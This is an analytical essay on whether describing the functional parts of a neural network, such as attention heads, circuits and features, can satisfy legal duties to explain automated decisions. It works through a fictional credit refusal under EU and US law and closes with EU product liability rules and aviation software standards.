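# Decomposing Neural Networks into Functional Parts as a Basis for Legal Accountability

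## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers a computer adjusted until the results were good. Companies and public bodies use such networks to help make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, for which the law often requires someone to give reasons. The people who built the network can rarely say why it scored one applicant worse than another. Some researchers propose dividing the network into parts, stating what each part does, and giving those statements to a regulator, a court or the affected person as the justification for the decision.

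A per-component justification describes what each part of a neural network did to produce a decision and explains why that part's work is acceptable. Suppose a lender feeds two years of an applicant's bank transactions into a network, along with a few fixed facts such as her income. The network estimates her chance of default at 11%, and the lender refuses her because its limit is 8%. When she asks why, the lender sends her an account of each part of the network. The early layers sorted her transactions into categories such as wages, rent and card repayments. One component matched each wage payment with the bills that came after it. A later group of neurons measured how irregular her wages were, and the last layer combined that irregularity with her existing debts to produce the 11% estimate. For each part, the lender also explains why its work is acceptable. For instance, irregular wages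 predict missed payments and are not a protected characteristic like sex or race.

The applicant and her figures are fictional, but banks do use networks of this kind. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which the digital bank Nubank trained on raw transaction histories to predict default and then deployed to every customer in one of its markets. The gain was a modest 1.25% relative improvement in a standard measure of how reliably a model ranks people who default above people who repay. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network at Revolut, which turns a customer's banking events into a list of numbers. A simple linear model can then turn that list into a credit score. The linear model is easy to read, since it only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but nobody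 gave the numbers in the list a meaning.

### The parts of a network

A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. It changes from applicant to applicant, while the weights w and the constant b stay fixed after training. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel and pass their activations to the next layer.

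The lender's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and transformers also have parts called attention heads. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024) explains them for readers in finance. A head moves information from one position in a sequence to another. It computes a query vector q for the current transaction, and a key vector and a value vector for each transaction in the history. The head's output is an average of the values, weighted by softmax(qᵀK/√d), where K collects the keys, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A transaction counts for more when its key fits the query well, so a head could match a rent payment with the wages that preceded it.

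Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final score comes from that total. An analyst can therefore calculate how much any one head contributed, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. Golgoon and his co-authors, who worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on prompts that asked it to identify possible breaches of fair-lending law. They then checked the result by activation patching, which means copying a component's activity from one run of the network into another to see what changes. Of the five heads that stood out, three (10.2, 10.7 and 11.3, where the first number is the layer) pushed towards the answer and two (9.6 and 10.6) pushed against it. These results show which heads affected the answer, but it takes further study to establish what a head such as 10.2 does, and whether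 it does the same on other prompts.

Engineers choose a network's layers, neurons and attention heads before training begins. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish this architecture from the structure that the network acquires in training, and they think the acquired structure is the one worth explaining. Researchers describe it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as irregular wages, that the network represents internally. The representation is usually a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one task.

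The standard example comes from image recognition. As Rabiza recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, researchers at OpenAI traced how a network called InceptionV1 detects curves. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors. This arrangement developed during training, without any engineer specifying it.

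The lender's account of the refusal mixes the two kinds of part without saying so. An engineer created "the last layer", and its boundary is on record, whereas "the group of neurons that measured irregular wages" is a research finding that could be wrong. The word "feature" is ambiguous in a similar way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. An analyst can measure the pattern, but the claim in the lender's letter that it stands for irregular wages, and not for seasonal work or holding two jobs, is an interpretation.

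### Accountability

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, criticizes this and defines accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may face consequences for a bad answer. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, but they have to be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens likewise does not count transparency as accountability, because an institution can publish everything it has without anyone in particular being there to examine it.

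Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition fits a lender well. The lender is the actor, and a regulator or court is the forum. The applicant can also be a forum, though her judgement has little effect unless a regulator or court backs her. The network is neither actor nor forum, because it has no obligations and nothing to lose. An "accountable network" can therefore only mean a network whose owner can answer for it.

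The lender has to justify its own conduct, and a description of heads and neurons covers only part of that. Even a perfect account of the network would not explain why someone at the lender set the limit at 8%, or why someone decided that two years of bank transactions were a fair basis for judging an applicant.

A mechanistic account should, however, work well for a forum that can ask questions. Suppose the regulator asks what would have happened had the applicant's wages been regular. A lender that knows how its network works can predict the answer, and the regulator can have someone run the network to check. Kästner and Crook give a real example. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Many explanation tools would highlight the label as the influential part of the image, but that does not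 explain why the label affected the classification more than the apple did. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones predictable.

Kästner and Crook connect this kind of understanding with the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But their concern is safety, which requires less than justification does. An overseer who can predict the system's next mistake has most of what she needs, while an applicant who was refused wants to know whether the refusal was right.

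### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for per-component justification needs five premises.

1. The network divides into parts whose boundaries are not arbitrary.
2. Each part has one function, and someone can state it.
3. The account of these functions is faithful to what the network did, and another analyst would reproduce it.
4. People can read the functions as human reasons.
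5. Giving such reasons discharges the lender's legal duty.

The first three premises follow the usual steps of reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, describes these steps as decomposing the network, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. An engineer can stop there, but the lender still has to turn the result into reasons and show that the law accepts them, so the last two premises need support from outside interpretability research.

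Sharkey and colleagues describe finding non-arbitrary boundaries in a network as carving it at its joints, and they report that the obvious divisions work badly. Single neurons and single attention heads tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and whole layers are too coarse. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on the researcher's purpose.

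That view is sensible for science, but it works less well in a dispute, because the lender has purposes too, and one of them is to avoid liability. The premise can probably hold without a uniquely correct division, but then something other than the lender's convenience has to determine which division is used. For example, a regulator might set the method of division before anyone knows what account it will produce.

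Each part needs to have only one function because the lender defends a part by justifying its function. The lender's explanation about irregular wages justifies a group of neurons only if the group has no other function. If the group also responds to money sent abroad, the lender has left out the more important function, since money sent abroad may track national origin.

The third premise joins two conditions, accuracy and agreement between auditors, and the first does not guarantee the second. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how much circuit-based evidence shifts with the analyst's choices, opens with the standard that a legal use would impose: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism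 in a network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. An applicant with a deadline for her appeal may not be able to wait, as researchers can, for a third study.

An accurate and reproducible account also doesn't have to contain anything a loan officer would call a reason, such as "Your wages were irregular." A network might predict default just as well from the spacing between small card payments, in a combination that has no name. The lender could then describe the component correctly and still have nothing to tell the applicant that she could understand or dispute.

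The fifth premise is legal, and it varies with the duty involved. In the United States, a lender that denies a credit application must give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. For credit scoring systems, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Interpretability research can help a lender find out what its network did with the applicant's data, but it cannot settle whether a sentence about a group of neurons counts as a reason under that rule.

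### The strongest published case

Aadit Sengupta, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu made the strongest case for the proposal in their 2025 position paper, *Interpretability as Alignment*. They want developers to treat interpretability as a design constraint instead of adding explanations afterwards. They argue that if a network consisted of modular circuits that an outsider could trace, a regulator could check whether its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms.

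Sengupta and his co-authors start from a weakness of behavioural tests, which can show that a system fails without showing why. A regulator could, for example, send the lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. They would keep such tests and add causal experiments inside the network, such as activation patching, whose results a third party could reproduce. Each party's access to the network's interior would depend on its role, so a lender could open its network to an auditor without publishing it. The general idea has support elsewhere in finance. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat (2025) expects mechanistic interpretability to become vital to the sector as language models spread, but grants that few firms have adopted it so far.

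Discrimination is a demanding example. A lender can explain a single refusal by identifying the few components that mattered most to it, but to show that the network does not discriminate, it must account for every component, including those nobody has examined. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats a closely related problem, whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, as largely unsolved even when the model's weights are public, which a lender's usually are not. Modular design might make the problem smaller by limiting where in the network a forbidden rule could be, and this is perhaps the best argument for building networks that way from the start.

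The authors have a commercial interest in banks wanting interpretable models, which is a reason to read their argument closely but not to think it false. Seth is a research scientist at Lexsi Labs, formerly AryaXAI Alignment Labs, and names Sengupta among the people he has mentored there. Sankarapu heads the company. In December 2025, the same month Seth presented the paper at a workshop in Copenhagen, the software firm Aurionpro launched an AI platform for banks. In its stock-exchange filing, Aurionpro (2025) describes Lexsi Labs as the platform's research and "governance backbone" and lists underwriting assistance and automated credit memos among the platform's functions.

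The paper also acknowledges obstacles to its proposal. According to the paper, networks encode features in overlapping and distributed ways that do not map cleanly onto human concepts. Explanations are hard to validate and can mislead by reflecting what the analyst expected to find, and no automated tools yet work at the scale of the largest models. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", in which a firm produces explanations for show and so undermines the audit. If these concessions are accurate, they put the first four premises in doubt for today's networks. This is presumably why the paper calls for new networks with modularity and "audit hooks" built in, and for trials on medium-sized open models first.

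The paper offers less support for the fifth premise. It leaves pilot audits with regulators to future work. It also names certification bodies, insurers and the officials who write procurement standards as recipients of the evidence, but they can all hire someone to read a technical file, while the woman who was refused a loan has only the letter.

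## The explanation owed to the person affected

The explanation that the refused applicant can demand depends on where she lives. In the European Union she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and, in principle, the AI Act, and in the United States on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explanation rules in these laws do not refer to neurons, layers or any other part of a model, so a lender that wants to explain a refusal by describing the model's components has to fit that description to legal duties defined in other terms.

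### A ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary to enter into a contract, but the organisation must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that scholars have long argued over whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained.

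The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind her score. D&B pleaded trade secrecy. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the profile behind the refusal. A federal court ruled against D&B in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already told her enough. CK challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert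 to determine what D&B owed her. The expert's minimum had four items:

- the personal data that D&B had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that D&B gave CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

D&B should also supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the information. With all this, she could have recomputed her own score. That is a reasonable request for a scorecard with a dozen factors, but for a neural network the "formula" would be the network itself, with all its weights.

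The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions, rather than adopting the expert's list. It held that people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how the "mechanism involved" in the decision functioned, and of the result (paragraph 57). The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). Neither a complex formula nor a "detailed description of all the steps" meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it (paragraph 61). The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how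 far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62).

An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

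The phone company turned CK away, but D&B, which had only supplied the score, had the duty to explain. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) the Court had already held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a person really makes it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation but does not merely rubber-stamp it. The lender in the running example applies its 8% limit automatically, so Article 22 covers the refusal.

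Both GDPR articles remain unamended in December 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (EUR-Lex), which amended the AI Act in July, does not change the GDPR apart from narrow exceptions that do not concern explanations. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of the same "Digital Omnibus" package, and the digital rights network EDRi criticises this in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Legislators are still working on the remaining parts of the package, and the IT security firm usd expects agreement on them in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

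### Mechanism, procedure and steps

Supporters of per-component justification can find encouragement in the judgment. The Court used the word "mechanism" and required an explanation of what the organisation "actually applied", so a plausible account is not enough. D&B's account of equal weighting did not match the profile that led to the refusal, and in paragraph 65 the Court required D&B to explain how the actual profile was produced. A lender that has traced the computation inside its network should know what it actually applied better than one that guesses from inputs and outputs.

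Paragraph 59 poses an obvious difficulty for a component account. An account that runs from the early layers through an attention head and a group of neurons to the last layer describes steps, and the more complete the lender makes it, the more closely it resembles what the Court held to be insufficient. The Court did not forbid such a description, so the lender could attach one to a short explanation as an annex, but the short explanation would have to satisfy the law by itself.

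"Mechanism" probably also means something less technical than an engineer might hope. The Court took "procedure" and "principles" from a comparison of translations of the GDPR, because the Czech and Polish versions use words with those meanings where the English has "logic". It interpreted "meaningful" in the same way, alongside Dutch and Portuguese words for "useful" and a Romanian word for "relevant". "Procedure" and "principles" are ordinary words for how an organisation went about something. The lender's procedure might be to take two years of transactions, estimate the chance of default and refuse anyone above 8%. One of its principles might be that irregular income counts against an applicant. An applicant can follow the stages in this account without knowing that the network has layers.

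A component account may be more useful where the lender claims trade secrecy, because a court or an authority then reads it first. The expert in CK's case was advising a judge, and a judge can appoint someone who understands attention heads. But the person affected still needs an explanation she can follow.

### Explanation by changed inputs

Paragraph 62 describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to be different in the input for the result to change. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved him if he were 50 or younger. Górski distinguishes this from actionable recourse, which tells people what they can do about a refusal. The applicant cannot change his age, but he might be able to cancel some credit cards.

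In symbols, let x be the applicant's data and f(x) the network's estimate of her chance of default. A counterfactual explanation presents an altered set of data x′ that meets the lender's limit,

f(x′) ≤ 8%,

and that differs from x as little as possible. To find x′, an analyst only has to run the network on altered data. No knowledge of its components is necessary.

Suppose the lender does this for the refused applicant, whose debt repayments take up 31% of her income, and obtains these estimates:

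| | Repayments at 31% of income | Repayments at 20% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular wages | 11% (her actual estimate) | 7% |
| Regular wages | 6% | 4% |

Either change would have got her the loan. If the lender told her only about her repayments, the statement would be true, but she still would not know that her wages mattered. The definition does not fully solve this problem, because the "smallest" change depends on how the lender measures changes. There is no natural way to compare a month's delay in a wage payment with a few hundred euros of debt, so the lender has some freedom to choose the answer it prefers.

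Altering the input to a network like this one takes some judgement, because the input is a list of dated payments with no entry for "regularity of wages". To make the wages regular, an analyst has to move the wage payments to new dates and decide whether to move the rent and card payments that followed them too. A different choice could easily change the 6% in the table to 7%.

A court can check a counterfactual statement by having someone run the network, but testing a description of neurons takes much more work.

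### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The Consumer Credit Directive deals with the applicant's situation more directly than the GDPR does. As Górski sets out, Article 18(8) gives her a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of her creditworthiness assessment whenever it involves automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee make the final decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. *Los derechos del consumidor*, by Guillem Izquierdo, lists two further safeguards, the rights to express a point of view and to request a review of the assessment and its outcome. The 2023 directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so they are very new, and the applicant's exact rights depend on her country's legislation.

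Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. It applies when a deployer, the body that uses an AI system, bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment, education and credit scoring, and Article 86 excludes only those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should also give her a basis for exercising her rights.

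This explanation is about the decision and the system's role in it. If a loan officer received the 11% estimate and could overrule it, that would be part of the system's role. An attention head's function would be relevant only if describing it helped to convey one of the decision's main elements, and there would usually be a shorter way to do that.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already requires an explanation. That seems right for an ordinary consumer loan, but Article 86 still applies to someone an employer rejects with the help of an AI system.

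The amended Article 113 supports 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 begins to apply. It keeps that date as the general date of application, and for Annex III systems it postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and did not change, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. Secondary sources disagree about the date. The online edition of *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the article's practical reach to the timetable for high-risk systems, which would mean 2 December 2027.

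The later date is still arguable, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III's date of application, unless the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. If that date is December 2027, as it seems to be for Annex III systems, a company could argue that every such system in use today is exempt. So although Article 86 formally applies in December 2026, an affected person would be unwise to rely on it alone.

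### The American notice

Regulation B requires the principal reasons in an adverse action notice to be specific. A lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A notice that said "Our network put you at 11% and our limit is 8%" would therefore not comply.

The regulation's official commentary adds detail, much of which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The reasons must relate only to factors that the scoring system scored, and must describe those factors accurately. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the sample form does not list the true reason, the lender does not satisfy the rule by ticking the nearest one.

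The commentary also limits the duty. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must disclose it, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A component account would mostly explain how and why the factor affected the decision, which American law does not require in the notice.

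Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to give applicants the reasons so that they could improve their credit or correct a mistake. A list of factors serves both aims fairly well if the list is accurate.

In its circular, the CFPB applied the rule to complex algorithms and concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but did not change the statute, the regulation or the commentary, and the passages quoted in the circular contain no exception for complicated technology. The duty appears to have still been in force in November 2026, when *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating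 Explanation Faithfulness* described the notice and its principal reasons as a current legal requirement.

The same paper examines a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons. The procedure uses a method called B-Shap, which divides the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the input factors. In the table, the reference could be an applicant with regular wages and low repayments, whose estimate is 4%. Irregular wages add 3 percentage points if they change first (from 4% to 7%) and 5 points if they change second (from 6% to 11%), for an average of 4. Higher repayments add 2 or 4 points, for an average of 3. Together, these averages account for the 7-point gap between 4% and 11%. The procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the factors they list, so a notice with room for one reason would mention the wages. Other measures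 of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently, but this method and the regulation both deal with input factors.

### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the lender drafts two letters with the same opening and closing. Both begin:

> An automated system estimated an 11% chance that you would default on this loan. We do not lend when the estimate is above 8%. No member of staff took part in the decision.

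Both end by telling her that she may send the lender her view of the decision and ask a member of staff to review it. The first letter lists components:

> The system's early layers sorted your bank transactions into categories such as wages, rent and card repayments. An attention head matched each wage payment with the bills that came after it. A group of neurons measured how irregular your wages were, and its activation was high. The last layer combined this activation with your existing debts to produce the estimate. We consider what each part did acceptable. For instance, irregular wages predict missed payments and are not a protected characteristic.

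The second lists input factors:

> The system used your income and two years of transactions from your bank account. What counted most against you was that your wages arrived at irregular intervals and your debt repayments took up 31% of your income. If your wages had arrived regularly, your estimate would have been 6%. If your repayments had taken up 20% of your income, it would have been 7%. We would have approved the loan in either case.

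Under the GDPR, the factor letter is much safer than the component letter. It identifies the data the lender used and shows how different data would have changed the result, which the CJEU suggested may suffice. The applicant can also use it to contest the decision, by checking whether the lender mistook transfers from a relative for wages or pointing out that she has since paid off one of her debts. In the component letter, she would have to find the same two facts in a description of steps she cannot check. A judge might still accept that letter because it contains those facts, but the sentences about layers and neurons would not be the reason.

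Neither letter satisfies the Consumer Credit Directive, because neither mentions the risks of automated processing. Adding a sentence on how often the estimates are wrong might fix both. The directive also requires an explanation of the logic of the processing. The component letter arguably gives more of this, but in a form few consumers would find comprehensible. Górski would probably find both letters inadequate, since he thinks the right to explanation covers a legal justification for the refusal as well as a technical account of it. The factor letter does at least help the applicant with Article 18(3), which restricts lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial and economic circumstances. She can see what information the lender used and object if any of it falls outside those limits.

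If Article 86 of the AI Act applied, the opening that both letters share would already explain the system's role. The main elements of the decision are presumably the estimate, the limit and the circumstances that raised the estimate above it. The factor letter states all of these plainly, while the component letter mostly describes the elements of the system.

The shared opening alone would fail Regulation B, because it states only that the applicant missed a qualifying score. The factor letter adds two specific reasons, and the sentences about other possible estimates go beyond what the regulation requires. The component letter gives roughly the same reasons, so a court could find it compliant too, but most of it describes how the factors had their effect. Its defence of irregular wages is also unnecessary in a notice, though the lender might need it to answer a claim of discrimination.

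These results assume that the factor letter is true, which is harder to establish for this network than for an ordinary scorecard. On a scorecard, the lender chooses and names the factors in advance. Here, the network received dated payments, and someone at the lender decided afterwards that the irregularity of the wages mattered. The network may have responded instead to the spacing of small card payments, which tends to become uneven when wages do. The letter would then give the wrong reason, much as if the lender had ticked the nearest box on the form, and it would not meet the GDPR's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied".

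The lender can test for this mistake by changing the wage dates while keeping the card payments fixed, and then doing the reverse. It can also look inside the network for components that respond to only one of them. In a footnote to the withdrawn circular, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Research on components could provide some of that validation. The lender would keep the research on file and send the applicant the factor letter, corrected if the tests pointed to the card payments.

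## What regulators and courts ask about components

A bank supervisor may inspect the lender's file on its network, an authority that enforces the AI Act may demand it, and a judge may order the lender to disclose it. These readers have time and can hire experts, so they might find a description of neurons and attention heads useful, even though it would fail in a letter to the applicant. The case for justifying each component would be much stronger if regulators and courts already expected it.

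Regulators and courts generally don't ask about the components inside a neural network. Article 86 of the EU AI Act and the CJEU's judgment on credit scores concern the person affected and don't address neurons, and neither do the rules written for regulators and courts. Those rules cover whole systems, or parts that somebody built or bought. Aviation developers have long justified software piece by piece, but regulators are relaxing that practice for neural networks.

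### The technical file under the AI Act

The provider of a high-risk AI system must draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market and keep it available to national authorities for ten years afterwards. Annex IV of the AI Act lists the minimum contents, and its point 2 comes closest to a component account. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the provider must describe, among other things:

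- in general terms, the logic by which the system and its algorithms work
- "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made"
- what the designers optimised the system for, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the architecture, "explaining how software components build on or feed into each other"
- the measures needed "to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by deployers

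The lender in the running example built its own network, so it is both provider and deployer. It could write most of this without looking inside the network. The general logic is the procedure it would describe to an applicant, from reading her transactions to applying the 8% limit. The software components are a program that fetches the transactions, another that cleans them, the network, and a program that compares the estimate with the limit.

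Point 2 does require a kind of justification, but only for design choices that people make. Nobody at the lender chose to have a group of neurons that measures irregular wages, so the lender has no rationale to record for it. If the lender had built the network in separate stages, that division would be a design choice and the lender would have to explain it.

Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider's instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, which implies that some systems will have no such capacity. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Circuit analysis could be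 one of those methods, but the article does not require anyone to develop better ones. Overseers must also be able to override an output or stop the system, and they can do both without knowing which neurons produced an error.

Research on components could still enter the file through point 3 of Annex IV, which covers foreseeable sources of risk to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Article 13 also requires the provider to warn deployers of known circumstances that could create such risks. The Act does not require the lender to study the model's components, but suppose its analyst does and discovers that the group of neurons for irregular wages also responds to money sent abroad. The lender would then know of a possible source of discrimination, and a file that left it out would be hard to defend.

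None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Small and mid-sized companies will be able to file a simplified version of the technical documentation. The Commission can also amend Annex IV where technical progress makes this necessary. It could therefore add circuits to the list, though it would presumably first want evidence that different analysts would report the same circuits.

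### Whether a circuit is a "software component"

The Act does not define "component" on its own, so a supporter of the proposal could argue that a circuit qualifies. Circuits run as software and feed into each other, as the line detectors and curve detectors of InceptionV1 do. The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" also gives the argument some support. Elsewhere the Act uses "learnable parameters" for the values that training adjusts, which in a neural network are the weights. Read literally, point 2 would require the provider to explain what the weights do.

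The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. The phrase about parameters comes right after the words on what the system should optimise for, in a passage on design specifications, so it more naturally means the settings that designers chose. Article 25 covers third parties that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system, and nobody can supply a circuit separately from its network. The definition of a "safety component" refers to the component's "intended purpose", and although a circuit may have a function, nobody intended it to have one.

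A court would therefore probably treat the whole trained network as one software component. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply before December 2027. Even under this narrow reading, an authority can make a reasoned request for any information needed to show that a system complies. If a discrimination dispute depended on a particular group of neurons, the request could cover the lender's analysis of those neurons.

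### Defective products

Product liability law defines a component more broadly. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product or connects with it.

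This directive compensates people only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, so the refused applicant cannot use it. A fictional patient provides a different example. His insulin pump uses a neural network to choose his doses, which are slightly too high for several weeks, until he collapses and injures himself.

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, which implies that someone manufactured the component. For the pump's network, that is the company that supplied it. A circuit in the network is intangible and part of the pump, but calling it a component would only lead back to the same company.

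The patient does not have to locate the fault. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law demands. The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be very difficult with a neural network, and the directive helps him in two ways.

Article 9 allows the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the patient has made his claim plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider trade secret protection, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Such an order could cover the manufacturer's records if it had already traced the network's circuits, but the wording suggests that the patient could not force it to trace them if it had not.

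Article 10 can work against manufacturers who don't look inside their networks. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. He might do so by pointing to similar injuries among other users. The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption, which is harder if the network is opaque.

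The manufacturer's simplest rebuttal would be to run the network on the patient's recorded glucose readings and show that the doses were right, which requires no circuit analysis. But suppose the other users' overdoses came from a circuit that misreads one brand of sensor, and this patient's pump used a different brand. Describing the circuit would then help explain why their injuries are weak evidence about the cause of his.

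Two of the defences in Article 11 give circuit evidence a larger role. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence will become harder to use as researchers get better at finding faulty circuits. The other defence protects a company that modifies someone else's product. Suppose a firm retrains the pump's network for children and sells the result. If the change is substantial and the original manufacturer did not control it, the firm counts as a manufacturer too, but it is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". Comparing the circuits before and after retraining could show that the fault was already there. This defence is probably the best opportunity to use circuit evidence in any of these laws, because the legal question is about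 a part. It would still be difficult to prove, since ordinary retraining adjusts weights throughout a network.

### From requirements to lines of code

Engineers who write safety-critical software already do something close to per-component justification. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they write down what the software must do, divide this into smaller requirements, and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound whenever the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the lines that compare the altitude with 500 and the test that confirms the warning sounds. She can also start from any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

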